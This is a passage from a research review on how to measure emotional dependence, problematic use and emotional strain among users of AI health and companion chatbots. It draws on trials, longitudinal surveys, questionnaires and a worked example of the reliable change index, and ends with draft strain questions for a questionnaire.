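| Frequent use | She opens the app six times a day to log her pain and tablets | She keeps the log on paper |
| Working alliance | She has agreed a plan of hand exercises with the companion and feels it is on her side | She does the exercises anyway |
| Attachment | She feels close to it and looks forward to their chats | She misses it and phones her sister |
| Emotional dependence | She can't calm down after a bad day without it | She lies awake and keeps checking whether it is back |

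*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines a related term, *problematic use*, as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. The idea comes from research on gaming and other behavioural addictions. Its signs include constant preoccupation, discomfort when the activity is unavailable, and *tolerance*, or needing more of the activity to get the same effect. Someone who stays up until three every night reading a chatbot's answers about rare diseases may have problematic use without needing the chatbot for comfort. Suh and colleagues also cite Kardefelt-Winther's older warning against calling frequent use a problem when people can control it and it doesn't disrupt their lives.

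### What the questionnaires cover

| Measure | What it asks about | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| WHO-5, from the World Health Organization | Five positive feelings over two weeks, such as being cheerful, calm and rested | Illness can lower the answers on energy and rest |
| PHQ-4 | Two symptoms of depression and two of anxiety | Too short to diagnose either |
| PHQ-9 and GAD-7 | Nine symptoms of depression and seven of anxiety | The depression questions include tiredness, sleep and appetite, which illness and medicines also affect |
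| UCLA-8 | Eight questions about loneliness, such as feeling left out | How many people someone actually sees |
| Lubben-6 | How many relatives and friends someone sees or can turn to | Whether they feel lonely |
| AI dependence scale | Over-reliance, excessive use, harm to other parts of life, withdrawal and loss of control | Whether the person uses the AI to manage feelings |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Preoccupation, lost sleep, hiding use from others, and using ChatGPT to relieve anxiety | Whether distress came before the use |

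Questions about physical symptoms matter more in studies of health companions than of social ones. During an arthritis flare-up, poor sleep may lower a woman's WHO-5 score and raise her PHQ-9 score. Random assignment evens out these effects between groups, but researchers who track one person over time need to record flare-ups too.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* used the WHO-5, PHQ-4, UCLA-8 and Lubben-6, 23 questions in all. The answers fell into two moderately related groups, one mostly about mood and anxiety and the other about loneliness and social contact. In a long study, one short scale from each group at each wave would measure most of what all four do.

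Suh and colleagues shortened the problematic-use scale by dropping two questions, one about anxiety and irritability when people can't access the AI and one about failed attempts to cut down, because the dependence scale in the same survey already covered both topics. Distress at losing access is central to emotional dependence, so a low score on the shortened scale does not rule out dependence.

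### Two experiments that changed the chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. Researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it.

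Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the result means that no type did detectably better or worse than the others. It doesn't show whether using any chatbot for four weeks affects wellbeing. The trial could also have missed small effects. With about 327 people in each of the text and voice groups, a simple two-group comparison would often miss a difference below 0.2 standard deviations.

The relationship-seeking experiment was larger, with 2,028 participants who matched the British adult population in age, gender and race. Researchers adjusted the internal workings of Llama, a language model from Meta, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to talk about personal matters, including health, or to debate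 UK policy.

After a month, emotional health was the same with the friendly versions as with the cold ones. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the interval excludes any effect more than a quarter the size of what researchers conventionally call small. The friendly versions improved people's mood right after conversations by 2.5 percentage points more than the cold ones, so a study that measured mood only then would have reported a benefit, but this improvement shrank from session to session.

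People who talked about personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11). That difference would put the average person in the personal group at about the 48th percentile of the policy group.

To see whether the personal conversations had done harm or just less good, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the AI only once. The personal group did about as well as these people, and the policy group did better. This suggests that the personal group missed a benefit rather than being harmed, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. The size of the policy group's advantage is also uncertain. The paper reports it as 0.09 with an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, which may be a misprint because the estimate is so close to one end of the interval.

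Attachment did change. On a 100-point scale, people with a friendly version were about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. They had rated their sadness at 66 on average, compared with 36 for those who left without a goodbye, so their choice was consistent with the sadness they had reported.

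The researchers also grouped participants by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at parting rose or fell over the month. They saw signs of dependency in the 23% who grew sadder at parting while liking the AI less. That share alone isn't alarming, because random changes would put about a quarter of people in each of the four groups. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For people who got a friendly version and also talked about personal matters, it was one in 11. Even so, the study did not test whether people could manage their feelings without the AI, so sadness at the end of a conversation is closer to a sign of attachment than of dependence.

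### Following people for a year

In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Microsoft researchers asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while 60 others used AI as usual. Attachment rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second, but scores on the AI dependence scale rose by similar amounts, 9% and 10%. About 15% of each group ended the study with at least one symptom of dependence.

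The chatbot group came to rely on AI more for support. On a five-point scale, they rated their agreement that AI was a primary source of emotional support at 2.5, compared with 1.5 in the other group. They also disagreed slightly less strongly that AI had made their mental health problems worse. On average, both groups still disagreed with both statements. The weekly surveys had no standard mood scale, so the study provides much stronger evidence about attachment than about wellbeing.

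A year later, Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of the same 149 people. Problematic use was rare, with an average score of 1.6 out of 5 and only seven people above the midpoint. People who had been more motivated to use AI in 2024 scored higher in 2025, by 0.37 points for each standard deviation of motivation. Those who had used it at all for company or escape scored about half a point higher than those who had not.

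Problematic use seemed more closely related to what people used AI for than to how often they used it. Its correlation with emotional use, meaning using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, was 0.69, while its correlation with frequency was 0.44. In the researchers' analysis, emotional use accounted for 77% of the link between social motivation and problematic use, and frequency accounted for 22%.

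The emotional link is strong partly because the questions overlap. The problematic-use scale asks about turning to the AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to asking about managing feelings. Participants also answered both sets of questions in the same survey. The study did not measure problematic use in 2024, so some of the most motivated people may already have had it by then. People who dropped out had reported mental health conditions more often than those who stayed (74% against 47%), so the study may have lost some of those most at risk.

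*Living with AI Companions*, the study of Character.AI users, measured wellbeing in two surveys a year apart. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the first survey mostly still did at the second, and heavier use at the second survey went with lower wellbeing. Through this indirect link, each standard deviation of earlier use was associated with wellbeing 0.03 standard deviations lower, a significant but very small effect. Earlier use had no significant direct link with later wellbeing.

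Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, and the researchers argue that the chatbots displaced human company. But they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell, or that it fell after chatbot use rose. The heavy attrition is less worrying than it looks, because about 700 of the 743 people who didn't return had stopped using the recruitment website and could not be contacted. That probably has less to do with the chatbot than a decision to quit the study would.

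### Do heavy users do worse because of their use?

Heavy users did worse in the 981-person trial and the Character.AI study, but this doesn't establish that heavy use harms people. Distressed people may use chatbots more, or something else may cause both the distress and the use. Illness could easily do this to users of a health companion. If flare-ups made patients both use the companion more and feel low, heavy users would feel worse on average even if the companion had no effect on mood.

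| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| In a flare-up | 180, of whom 90 feel low | 120, of whom 60 feel low |
| Not in a flare-up | 140, of whom 28 feel low | 560, of whom 112 feel low |
| Everyone | 320, of whom 118 feel low (37%) | 680, of whom 172 feel low (25%) |

Heavy and light users feel low equally often, 50% of the time in a flare-up and 20% otherwise. Heavy users look 1.5 times as likely to feel low overall because more of them are in a flare-up. A researcher who recorded flare-ups would see this, but nobody can record every possible cause.

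There is some evidence that distress leads to use. *Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Folk and Dunn (2026) in which people who felt less connected to others went on to rely more on AI companionship. The follow-up by Suh and colleagues found a different pattern. Problematic use in 2025 was unrelated to loneliness in 2024 (a correlation of 0.03) but related to loneliness in 2025 (0.29). That would fit problematic use making people lonelier, or a recent event causing both. The evidence is weak either way because the original researchers deliberately recruited lonely people, and differences in loneliness can't predict much when most participants are lonely.

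Of these five studies, only the two randomised experiments can clearly separate a chatbot's effect from differences among its users, and neither randomised how much people used it. The 981-person trial therefore provides strong evidence that the type of chatbot mattered little, but weak evidence that heavy use is harmful. The relationship-seeking experiment can show that talking about personal matters caused slightly worse emotional health than debating policy, but not what would happen to someone who doubled their time with the AI.

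The Microsoft study comes closest to varying the amount of use, because it asked one group to have daily emotional conversations with a chatbot and balanced the two groups on gender, mental health conditions and earlier AI use. A year later, the groups did not differ significantly in problematic use, dependence or loneliness. But the follow-up had 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Those participants had also used the chatbot for five weeks because they were asked to, which is much less use than a year of heavy use by choice.

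The Character.AI researchers accounted for people's earlier wellbeing, so someone who was already unhappy in the first survey doesn't count as evidence of harm. But a job loss between the surveys could still have lowered someone's wellbeing and increased their use. With more waves of data, statistical methods can help address reverse causation, but they can't replace random assignment.

### How much of this applies to health companions

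These studies overlap with health use more than they appear to. Health was among the personal topics in the relationship-seeking experiment. The Microsoft researchers asked people to talk through physical and psychological symptoms, and those participants became more comfortable discussing their health with AI than the comparison group did. People also don't keep the two kinds of use separate. In the British sample, a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and most of them had used general chatbots rather than companion apps.

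The follow-up by Suh and colleagues is probably the most relevant to health, because practical motives such as finding information also predicted problematic use. Emotional use accounted for almost all of that link. Someone might start by asking a companion to explain a blood test and, a few months later, ask it every night whether they are going to be all right. Studies of health companions should therefore record at every wave what people use them for, even if the product is purely informational. Age was the only personal characteristic that predicted problematic use, and older people scored higher. Many people with chronic illnesses are old, but only four participants were over 65.

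The effect sizes are less likely to carry over to health companions. Most participants were not recruited because they were ill, and people who feel fairly well have less room to improve than someone newly diagnosed with heart failure. Their need for support may also be temporary, while an illness can give people a reason to seek reassurance for years. Character.AI is the least similar product, since its users talk to characters that include fictional figures and romantic partners. The findings about it are a good reason for a health study to measure time spent with other people, but a poor guide to that study's results. None of this research measured distress caused by a health tool itself, such as alarm when a companion misreads a scan.

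### The case for benefit

The best evidence that chatbots help comes from trials that compared them with no chatbot. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 32 randomised trials and found that AI support significantly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term. Systems that personalised their replies and responded with empathy had larger effects. Because the trials were randomised, the benefit can't be due to distressed people using chatbots more.

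Chatbots may also ease loneliness. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, who found that AI companions reduced loneliness more than other common technologies did, and as much as interacting with a person. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports on a trial that randomly divided 120 very lonely college students into two groups. One group followed a detailed plan for sharing their feelings with Replika and getting help with their studies. The help with studies may have contributed to the benefit.

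These results don't contradict the two experiments that found no effect. Those experiments compared one kind of chatbot with another, so they would show no difference if every kind helped equally. They also recruited people regardless of symptoms, whereas the Replika trial recruited people who were struggling.

The evidence for long-term benefit is weak. The meta-analysis found no significant long-term effect, and most of its trials did not follow people beyond eight weeks. A 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, also lasted eight weeks, with four weeks of daily use followed by four of use on demand. Another meta-analysis that Quan and colleagues cite found that chatbots reduced symptoms without significantly improving overall psychological wellbeing. People can become less anxious without becoming happier, which is a good reason to use the WHO-5 alongside a symptom scale.

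Short-term relief may be enough for some patients. A companion that eases someone's fear in the six weeks before an operation is useful even if the effect doesn't last. A benefit that ends after eight weeks is much less useful to someone with a lifelong illness.

### Judging support by what people can do without it

In a July 2026 paper on emotional dialogue, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should judge support by the abilities people keep as well as by how they feel after a conversation. They name four such abilities: regulating one's emotions, coping actively with problems, making decisions one stands behind, and staying connected with other people. They call a system a "comfort trap" if it helps in the moment while these abilities decline.

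One review examined the titles and abstracts of 91 papers to see what researchers currently measure. Sixty of the papers described building or testing a system, and 57 of those aimed mainly at relief. None of the 91 measured users' abilities or followed users over time. Abstracts leave things out, so the gap may be somewhat smaller than this suggests.

They propose measuring dependence as the share of upsetting moments that a person takes to the AI:

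$$\text{dependence} = \frac{N_{\text{AI}}}{N_{\text{AI}} + N_{\text{alone}} + N_{\text{people}}}$$

The three counts are the upsetting moments a person takes to the AI, handles alone, and handles with other people. If a woman has 40 upsetting moments in January, takes 10 to her companion, handles 20 alone and shares 10 with family, her score is 25%. If in July she has 16, takes 8 to the companion, handles 4 alone and shares 4, her score rises to 50%, although she was upset less than half as often and turned to the companion less. Wang and colleagues therefore want researchers to read the score alongside changes in a person's abilities and access to human support. Researchers would probably have to collect the counts with *momentary surveys*, a few questions sent to a person's phone several times a week, because few people remember 40 upsetting moments a month later.

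Another of their measures suits illness particularly well. It compares how a person does under stress with how similar people usually do under the same stress. If a flare-up typically lowers wellbeing by 12 points and one patient's falls by 5, she has done 7 points better than expected, though a plain before-and-after comparison would count her as worse. Working out the expected fall is difficult because it takes data on many patients with similar flare-ups.

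The proposal also covers the end of the service, including a shutdown or a change of model. Wang and colleagues cite research in which advance warning reduced people's sense of loss. A year-long study will probably include at least one model change, so researchers could ask about distress just before and after it.

A patient might reasonably want comfort rather than training in how to cope. Someone with a terminal illness, for example, has little reason to practise managing without a companion. Wang and colleagues' proposal allows for this because they consider reliance compatible with autonomy when people choose the help freely, direct it towards their own goals and judge the advice before taking it. They also accept that immediate relief can conflict with building abilities, and that a badly timed suggestion to call a friend can disrupt support.

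The proposal is still a theory with testable predictions. One is that systems designed to build coping skills will leave people better able to cope than systems designed only for relief, while giving equal or slightly less comfort at the time. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign people to one of the two systems, record their mood after conversations, and then ask how they handled bad days during a planned period without the system.

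## Emotional strain and how it might be assessed

Using a companion can also upset or tire people, for example if it wrongly tells a healthy person that their heart is failing. *Emotional strain* can refer to this, or to strain from illness or other parts of life that the companion might detect, for example when someone's messages grow more desperate after a diagnosis. Researchers have no agreed definition of the term in this setting.

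The first sense matters more for judging a companion, because the strain is a drawback of using it. In this sense, emotional strain is distress or emotional effort that comes from using the companion, beyond what the illness causes. The definition includes effort because someone can feel calm and still be worn out by logging every meal.

Psychotherapy researchers have struggled with a similar problem for longer. According to *No pain, no gain revisited*, good measures of therapy's negative effects have been hard to develop because those effects lack a clear definition. Splitting strain into parts that people can recognise in their own lives makes it easier to ask about.

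### Six kinds of strain

One kind of emotional strain is alarm at an answer or a score. In January 2026 a newspaper columnist gave ChatGPT Health ten years of Apple Watch data and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F, and he "freaked out and went for a run", he wrote in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*. His doctor disagreed with the grade and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for a further test. When the columnist repeated the question, the grade ranged from F to B. OpenAI said it could not reproduce such wide variation and was working to make the answers more stable.

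Accurate answers can alarm people too. The woman in Türkiye who learned from a chatbot that she had breast cancer would have been frightened no matter who told her. Only the extra distress of finding out before a doctor could explain the result would count as strain.

People can also feel guilty about missing goals. In *Designing KRIYA*, Zhu, Yoo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 students about health apps and a prototype AI companion. One student described seeing a low step count after a day with a lot of walking: "it feels like I let myself down." Some students were more comfortable with the prototype, which offered a realistic range for the day instead of a single target. The students tried it with invented data in a one-hour interview, so the study can't show whether guilt builds up or fades over months.

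Constant self-monitoring takes effort and can feed fear. In *Can I Trust My Body?*, Pan, Hui and Prpa (2026) analysed three years of Pan's own use of ChatGPT while he lived with panic disorder. During one panic attack he measured his blood pressure more than 30 times in half an hour. Another time, ChatGPT told him he could stop monitoring if his readings stayed normal for 48 to 72 hours, and he immediately asked, "Is my blood pressure stable now?" But monitoring also helped him. After an emergency visit he followed ChatGPT's suggestion to wear a glucose monitor for several weeks, so when he felt unwell he no longer had to guess whether his blood sugar was low. A count of measurements therefore can't show whether monitoring is a strain.

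Errors and forgetting frustrate users. The columnist's chatbot kept forgetting his age and gender. In the two-week study of an emotional-support companion by Quan and colleagues, participants wrote corrections in 4% of sessions, mostly because the companion had misread their feelings or situation, or had misremembered something. Their mood fell by 0.27 points on a nine-point scale in those sessions and rose by 0.56 points in the others, although starting mood was similar in both.

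Privacy is another source of unease. The columnist called OpenAI's privacy assurances "essentially a pinkie promise", because the American health privacy law does not cover ChatGPT. *Engaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based chatbots in digital health*, a review, includes a study in which people who saw more privacy risk in a health chatbot engaged with it less. The most uneasy users may therefore stop using a companion before researchers survey them.

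People can also feel loss when a companion changes or is discontinued. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Someone with heart failure whose companion shut down could lose a year of symptom notes as well as a familiar voice.

It isn't clear how common these kinds of strain are. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a 2026 survey, 11% of respondents reported negative experiences, such as feeling misunderstood or receiving incorrect information. In some cases the harm may be severe. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* reports on 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, seven of whom named distressing chatbot conversations as a source of stress. Three patients said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after conversations in which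 they felt rejected or dismissed. The study had too few patients to estimate a rate, and it had no comparison group.

### Strain, illness distress, anxiety and dependence

A man with type 2 diabetes might have all four at once. He is afraid of losing his sight (illness distress) and worries about money, work and his children for most of the day (general anxiety). He can't calm down at night without talking to his companion (emotional dependence), and he dreads its evening summary because it lists every high reading (strain).

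They can be separated by considering the same man with the same illness and life but no companion. He would still fear for his sight and worry in general, but he would not dread the summary. An outage would help to identify both dependence and strain, because he would struggle at night without the companion but be relieved to miss the summary. Dependence and strain overlap when a companion shuts down, because distress at losing it can be a sign of both.

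A companion can add to someone's distress while seeming to relieve it. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America warns that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can calm themselves by seeking reassurance from a chatbot, but that this often strengthens their need for reassurance over time. Someone in this position could honestly report that the companion helps, even while their fear between conversations grows. If that fear is worse than it would have been without the companion, it counts as strain, whether or not the person recognises the cause. Researchers would miss it if they asked only how the companion made people feel, so they also need to ask about fear between conversations.

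### What existing questionnaires catch

No validated questionnaire for strain caused by health chatbots appears to exist. Several related scales measure something else. *Emotional dependence on AI chatbots* introduces a scale of how much adolescents rely on chatbots for comfort, and *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, 2026) tests another dependence scale. The *Chatbot Rating Scale (CHARS)* measures the quality of health and social care chatbots. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) describes a 13-item prototype for anxiety about AI, which covers worries about jobs and about AI becoming conscious, as well as stress from interacting with it. The prototype was built with answers simulated by language models and had not yet been validated on people.

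The closest proposal comes from psychiatrists and psychologists who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, suggest rating five aspects of a patient's AI use: emotional reliance, reassurance and checking, seeing the AI as human, trust in its knowledge, and what it has displaced. Clinicians would record hours of use but leave them out of the score, because what the AI does for the patient matters more than how long they spend with it. They would rate benefits and interference with daily life separately. The proposal covers compulsive checking well but has no rating for privacy worries or guilt about missed goals. Zaboski and colleagues say its measurement properties are still unknown.

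Established health questionnaires each cover part of the problem.

| Questionnaire | What people rate | Strain it could pick up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety over two weeks | Alarm that lasts for days | The cause of the anxiety |
| Diabetes Distress Scale | 17 problems of living with diabetes, including feeling like a failure at the routine | Guilt, and the burden of monitoring | Whether the companion or the diabetes is responsible |
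| Whiteley Index, for health anxiety | Worry about having a serious illness | Repeated alarm | Brief scares, frustration and unease about privacy |
| Cyberchondria Severity Scale | Excessive and distressing online health searches | Alarm and compulsive checking | Conversations that people don't think of as searches |
| Treatment-burden questionnaires | The work of tablets, appointments and self-monitoring | The effort of monitoring | Fear of what an answer might mean |
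| Negative Effects Questionnaire | 32 unwanted events during psychological treatment | Most kinds of strain, along with their cause | Unease about privacy, and loss when a product changes |

The GAD-7's main weakness is that people rate how often a symptom bothered them without saying why. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026), a study of people who use a mental health AI, uses the two-question version, which has the same weakness. If scores rose, a researcher could not tell whether the cause was an alarming chatbot or something else, such as losing a job.

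The cyberchondria scale comes closer because it links distress to looking things up. The version in *Health Literacy and Sociodemographic Determinants of Cyberchondria* has 33 items, and a 12-item version would be short enough to repeat every month. Researchers could replace mentions of the internet with the companion in each item, but would then have to test the scale again. They also cannot assume that chatbots cause cyberchondria, since *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* concludes that direct evidence for this is not yet established.

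Average scores could also hide strain. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) cites research in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. If a companion made 50 anxious people two points worse and 50 calm people two points better, the average change would be zero. Researchers should measure health anxiety at the start and report results separately for people with high and low scores.

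### Adapting a questionnaire from psychotherapy

The Negative Effects Questionnaire is the best starting point because it includes a question about cause. Patients say whether an event happened, such as experiencing more unpleasant feelings, rate how badly it affected them from 0 to 4, and say whether the treatment or other circumstances caused it. In *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, its developers tested it on 653 people, some of them recruited through a self-help treatment delivered by smartphone. In *Side effects of the metacognitive training for depression*, researchers split the causes into the study treatment, another therapy and other circumstances.

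The same three steps would work for a companion. The draft questions below don't mention the companion, so people without one can answer them too.

| Kind of strain | Draft question about the past month |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Did an answer, score or test result about your health frighten you? |
| Guilt | Did you feel you had failed at looking after your health? |
| Effort of monitoring | Did keeping track of your health wear you out? |
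| Frustration | Did mistakes or forgetfulness in the health advice you received upset you? |
| Unease about privacy | Did you worry about who could see your health information? |
| Loss | Did a change in support you relied on, or its end, upset you? |

People who answer yes would rate how bad it was and choose the main cause from a list: the companion, the illness, a clinician, another app or website, or something else. Only events they attribute to the companion would count towards its strain score. If a woman rates fear of a companion's answer at 3 and exhaustion from her illness at 4, the companion's score is 3, not 7.

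Researchers would need to check with patients that the questions make sense and then test them on several hundred people. They should also report how often each kind of strain occurs, because a total would not show whether a companion frightens people or merely annoys them. *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia Comorbid With Chronic Pain* notes that there is no consensus on how to present results for negative effects, but that the usual recommendation is to report how often the most common ones occurred.

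Asking only about harm may lead people to expect it, which can make them feel worse. *No pain, no gain revisited* discusses this possible *nocebo effect* and describes a questionnaire that includes positive experiences for that reason. The chatbot survey in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) also included both positive and negative experiences, asking people about twelve possible outcomes of their conversations, from feeling calmer to having stronger urges to harm themselves. A strain questionnaire could pair each question about strain with a positive one, such as whether a health answer had reassured the user.

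### Questionnaires, momentary surveys, transcripts and wearables

Researchers could also look for strain in short surveys just after use, in the conversations themselves, and in data from a watch. All four methods have drawbacks for participants.

| Method | Privacy cost | How it could cause strain |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly questionnaire | Low, because people choose what to disclose | Questions about harm may lead people to expect it |
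| Momentary survey | Moderate, because the answers show when someone was upset | Frequent questions can keep a worry in mind |
| Automated reading of transcripts | High, because conversations include intimate details, sometimes about relatives | People may feel watched and censor themselves |
| Wearable signals | High, because the device records sleep, movement and heartbeat all day | A worrying number can start a new round of checking |

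Questionnaires have the best-documented accuracy, though not for strain. When Robert Spitzer and colleagues introduced the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire in 2006, a score of 10 or more identified 89% of people whom a clinician had diagnosed with generalised anxiety disorder and wrongly flagged 18% of those without it. Researchers who used the same cut-off to find strain would also wrongly flag people who were anxious for other reasons.

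Relief after a conversation can wear off within hours, so researchers should send momentary surveys just after use, again a few hours later, and at random times on days when people don't open the companion. These surveys have no published accuracy figure for strain, because people's own ratings are usually the standard for judging other methods. False alarms will be common if researchers blame the companion for every drop in mood after a conversation. Missing answers are also a problem, because someone having a panic attack probably won't fill in a survey.

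Automated reading of transcripts requires no extra effort from participants, but it is much better at judging whether people feel good or bad than how strongly they feel it. Quan and colleagues had a language model estimate participants' emotions from what they wrote, then compared the estimates with the participants' own ratings. The correlation was 0.67 for how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, but only 0.24 for how calm or agitated they were. Eight of the 19 participants described cases in which the system had misjudged the strength of their feelings. "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad," one said. The system also changed what another participant wrote, because she began to soften her wording to keep it from exaggerating her feelings.

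False alarms are also a problem in safety monitoring. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a program scanned conversations for signs of danger. Over two weeks it flagged 10 of 125 people (8%), and clinicians decided none of them needed a phone call. Some had mentioned death in connection with panic attacks or relatives. The researchers had deliberately made the program sensitive, and true cases were unlikely because they had excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts. Clinicians reviewed only the flagged conversations, so the study can't show how many true cases the program missed.

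Strain is probably uncommon in any given week, so even a fairly good detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are strained, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 8% of the others. It would correctly flag 40 people and wrongly flag 76, so about two in three alarms would be false. Such a detector could help researchers decide whom to ask about strain, but it couldn't give a reliable count of strained users.

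Transcripts also leave out what happens after the conversation. When ChatGPT told Pan to stop measuring his blood pressure, the conversation ended, and the records don't show whether he stopped. Privacy limits what researchers can check. Pan's co-authors did not inspect his private conversations, so nobody could check how he had classified ChatGPT's 792 relevant replies.

Wearable devices can record *heart-rate variability*, the variation in the time between heartbeats. It tends to fall under stress, but also after alcohol, poor sleep, an infection or hard exercise. In WESAD, a 2018 laboratory dataset, researchers distinguished stress from other states with up to 93% accuracy, using several body sensors on 15 people. They induced the stress with tasks such as public speaking, so they knew when it began. Researchers don't have that information in daily life, and accuracy in detecting stress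 in a laboratory is little help in judging whether a companion caused it.

The columnist went for a run after getting his F, so a watch would have recorded a racing heart mostly because of the run. Treating that reading as stress would have been a false alarm. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that his resting heart rate jumped whenever he bought a new watch, so in a year-long study, a change of device could be mistaken for a change in stress. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who reviewed ChatGPT's analysis, warned against relying mainly on heart-rate variability even to assess heart health. Researchers who use wearables should record every change of device and hide stress scores from participants where possible. They could use the signals to decide when to send a momentary survey, rather than as evidence of strain.

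### When a change is bigger than measurement noise

If someone's GAD-7 score rises from 6 to 9, they may be more anxious, or they may have answered a little differently on the day. The *reliable change index*, which the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax set out in its standard form in 1991, helps to decide. It depends on the standard deviation of people's scores, $SD$, and on the questionnaire's reliability, $r$, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences and not noise:

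$$RCI = \frac{\text{later score} - \text{earlier score}}{SD \times \sqrt{1-r} \times \sqrt{2}}$$

The change is *reliable* if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because noise alone would produce a change that large only about 5% of the time. Suppose the standard deviation is 4.5 points and the reliability is 0.85. The typical noise in one score is

$$4.5 \times \sqrt{1-0.85} = 1.74 \text{ points}$$

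Both scores contain noise, so the typical noise in their difference is larger, at $1.74 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.46$ points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a threshold of 4.8 points. GAD-7 scores are whole numbers, so a change must be at least 5 points to exceed it. The rise from 6 to 9 is too small, and so is a rise from 6 to 10, even though it reaches the usual cut-off for moderate anxiety.

The threshold would be 3.5 points with a reliability of 0.92 and 6.2 points with a reliability of 0.75. Researchers should choose the reliability figure before they see the results, because choosing it afterwards could let them make a companion look safer or more harmful. They should also prefer a figure from people who answered the questionnaire twice over a short period, because the index measures change over time.

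Noise will still produce some apparent harm. In a group of 400 people whose anxiety has not changed, about 10 would seem reliably worse after one comparison. Comparing every monthly score with the first would produce more false alarms, so researchers could require a rise to last for two months in a row. The index can also miss real harm. GAD-7 scores stop at 21, so someone who starts at 17 or above can't rise by 5 points however anxious they become.

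The 4.8-point threshold applies to one person, not to a group's average. Across 100 people, the noise in the average change is only about 0.25 points, so an average rise of 1 point could be clear evidence that the group changed, even if few people passed the threshold.

### Deciding whether the companion was responsible

A reliable change may have nothing to do with the companion, and the order of events gives some evidence of whether it does. Weinstock (2026), in *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?*, describes getting blood test results that showed raised iron stores and more than double the normal level of vitamin B12. She wondered whether she was dying, and only then asked ChatGPT. A survey given only after the conversation would have recorded her fear without showing that it began with the blood test results. The columnist's fear, by contrast, began when he got the F. To tell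 such cases apart, researchers need mood ratings from before and after the conversation.

The timing of a fear is better evidence that a companion caused it when the fear also matches the companion's reply. During one panic attack, Pan told ChatGPT that he had taken a sedative his doctor had prescribed for such attacks. ChatGPT replied with a list of serious reactions to watch for. His original fear had begun to ease, but he now worried that the medicine would harm him. This new fear followed the reply and concerned the danger it described, so the reply very probably caused it. Over the following years, ChatGPT's explanations also helped him become less afraid of the same medicine. A study would need to record both effects to judge the companion accurately.

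A control group shows what would have happened without the companion. Graupensperger and colleagues found that anxiety fell by about 0.3 standard deviations in two weeks, but everyone in their study had the chatbot. They also recruited people with at least mild symptoms, and people who join a study when they feel bad tend to feel better later, whatever they do. This *regression to the mean* can hide strain as well as exaggerate benefit, because a companion that slowed people's natural recovery would still appear to help.

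Suppose a trial gives a companion to 200 people and not to another 200. By the end, 24 people in the companion group and 14 in the control group have reliably worse anxiety. The best estimate is that the companion made about 10 people worse, but the figures don't show which 10 of the 24 they were. With groups of this size, chance could also explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 fewer to 21 more people with worse anxiety. Control participants may also use other chatbots without telling anyone, which Zaboski and colleagues call a silent confound, so researchers should ask both groups about all their AI use.

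Participants' own accounts can help explain individual cases. In the draft questionnaire, participants give the main cause of each event, and a short interview can follow when the answer is unclear. But people can misjudge causes, especially months later, and may excuse a companion they like. To address this, Pan and colleagues linked dated conversations to diaries, health records and accounts from relatives or friends. They also kept what Pan knew before a conversation separate from what ChatGPT told him and what he understood later. Doing this for one unusually well-informed person took a great deal of work, so a large study could do it only for a sample of cases.

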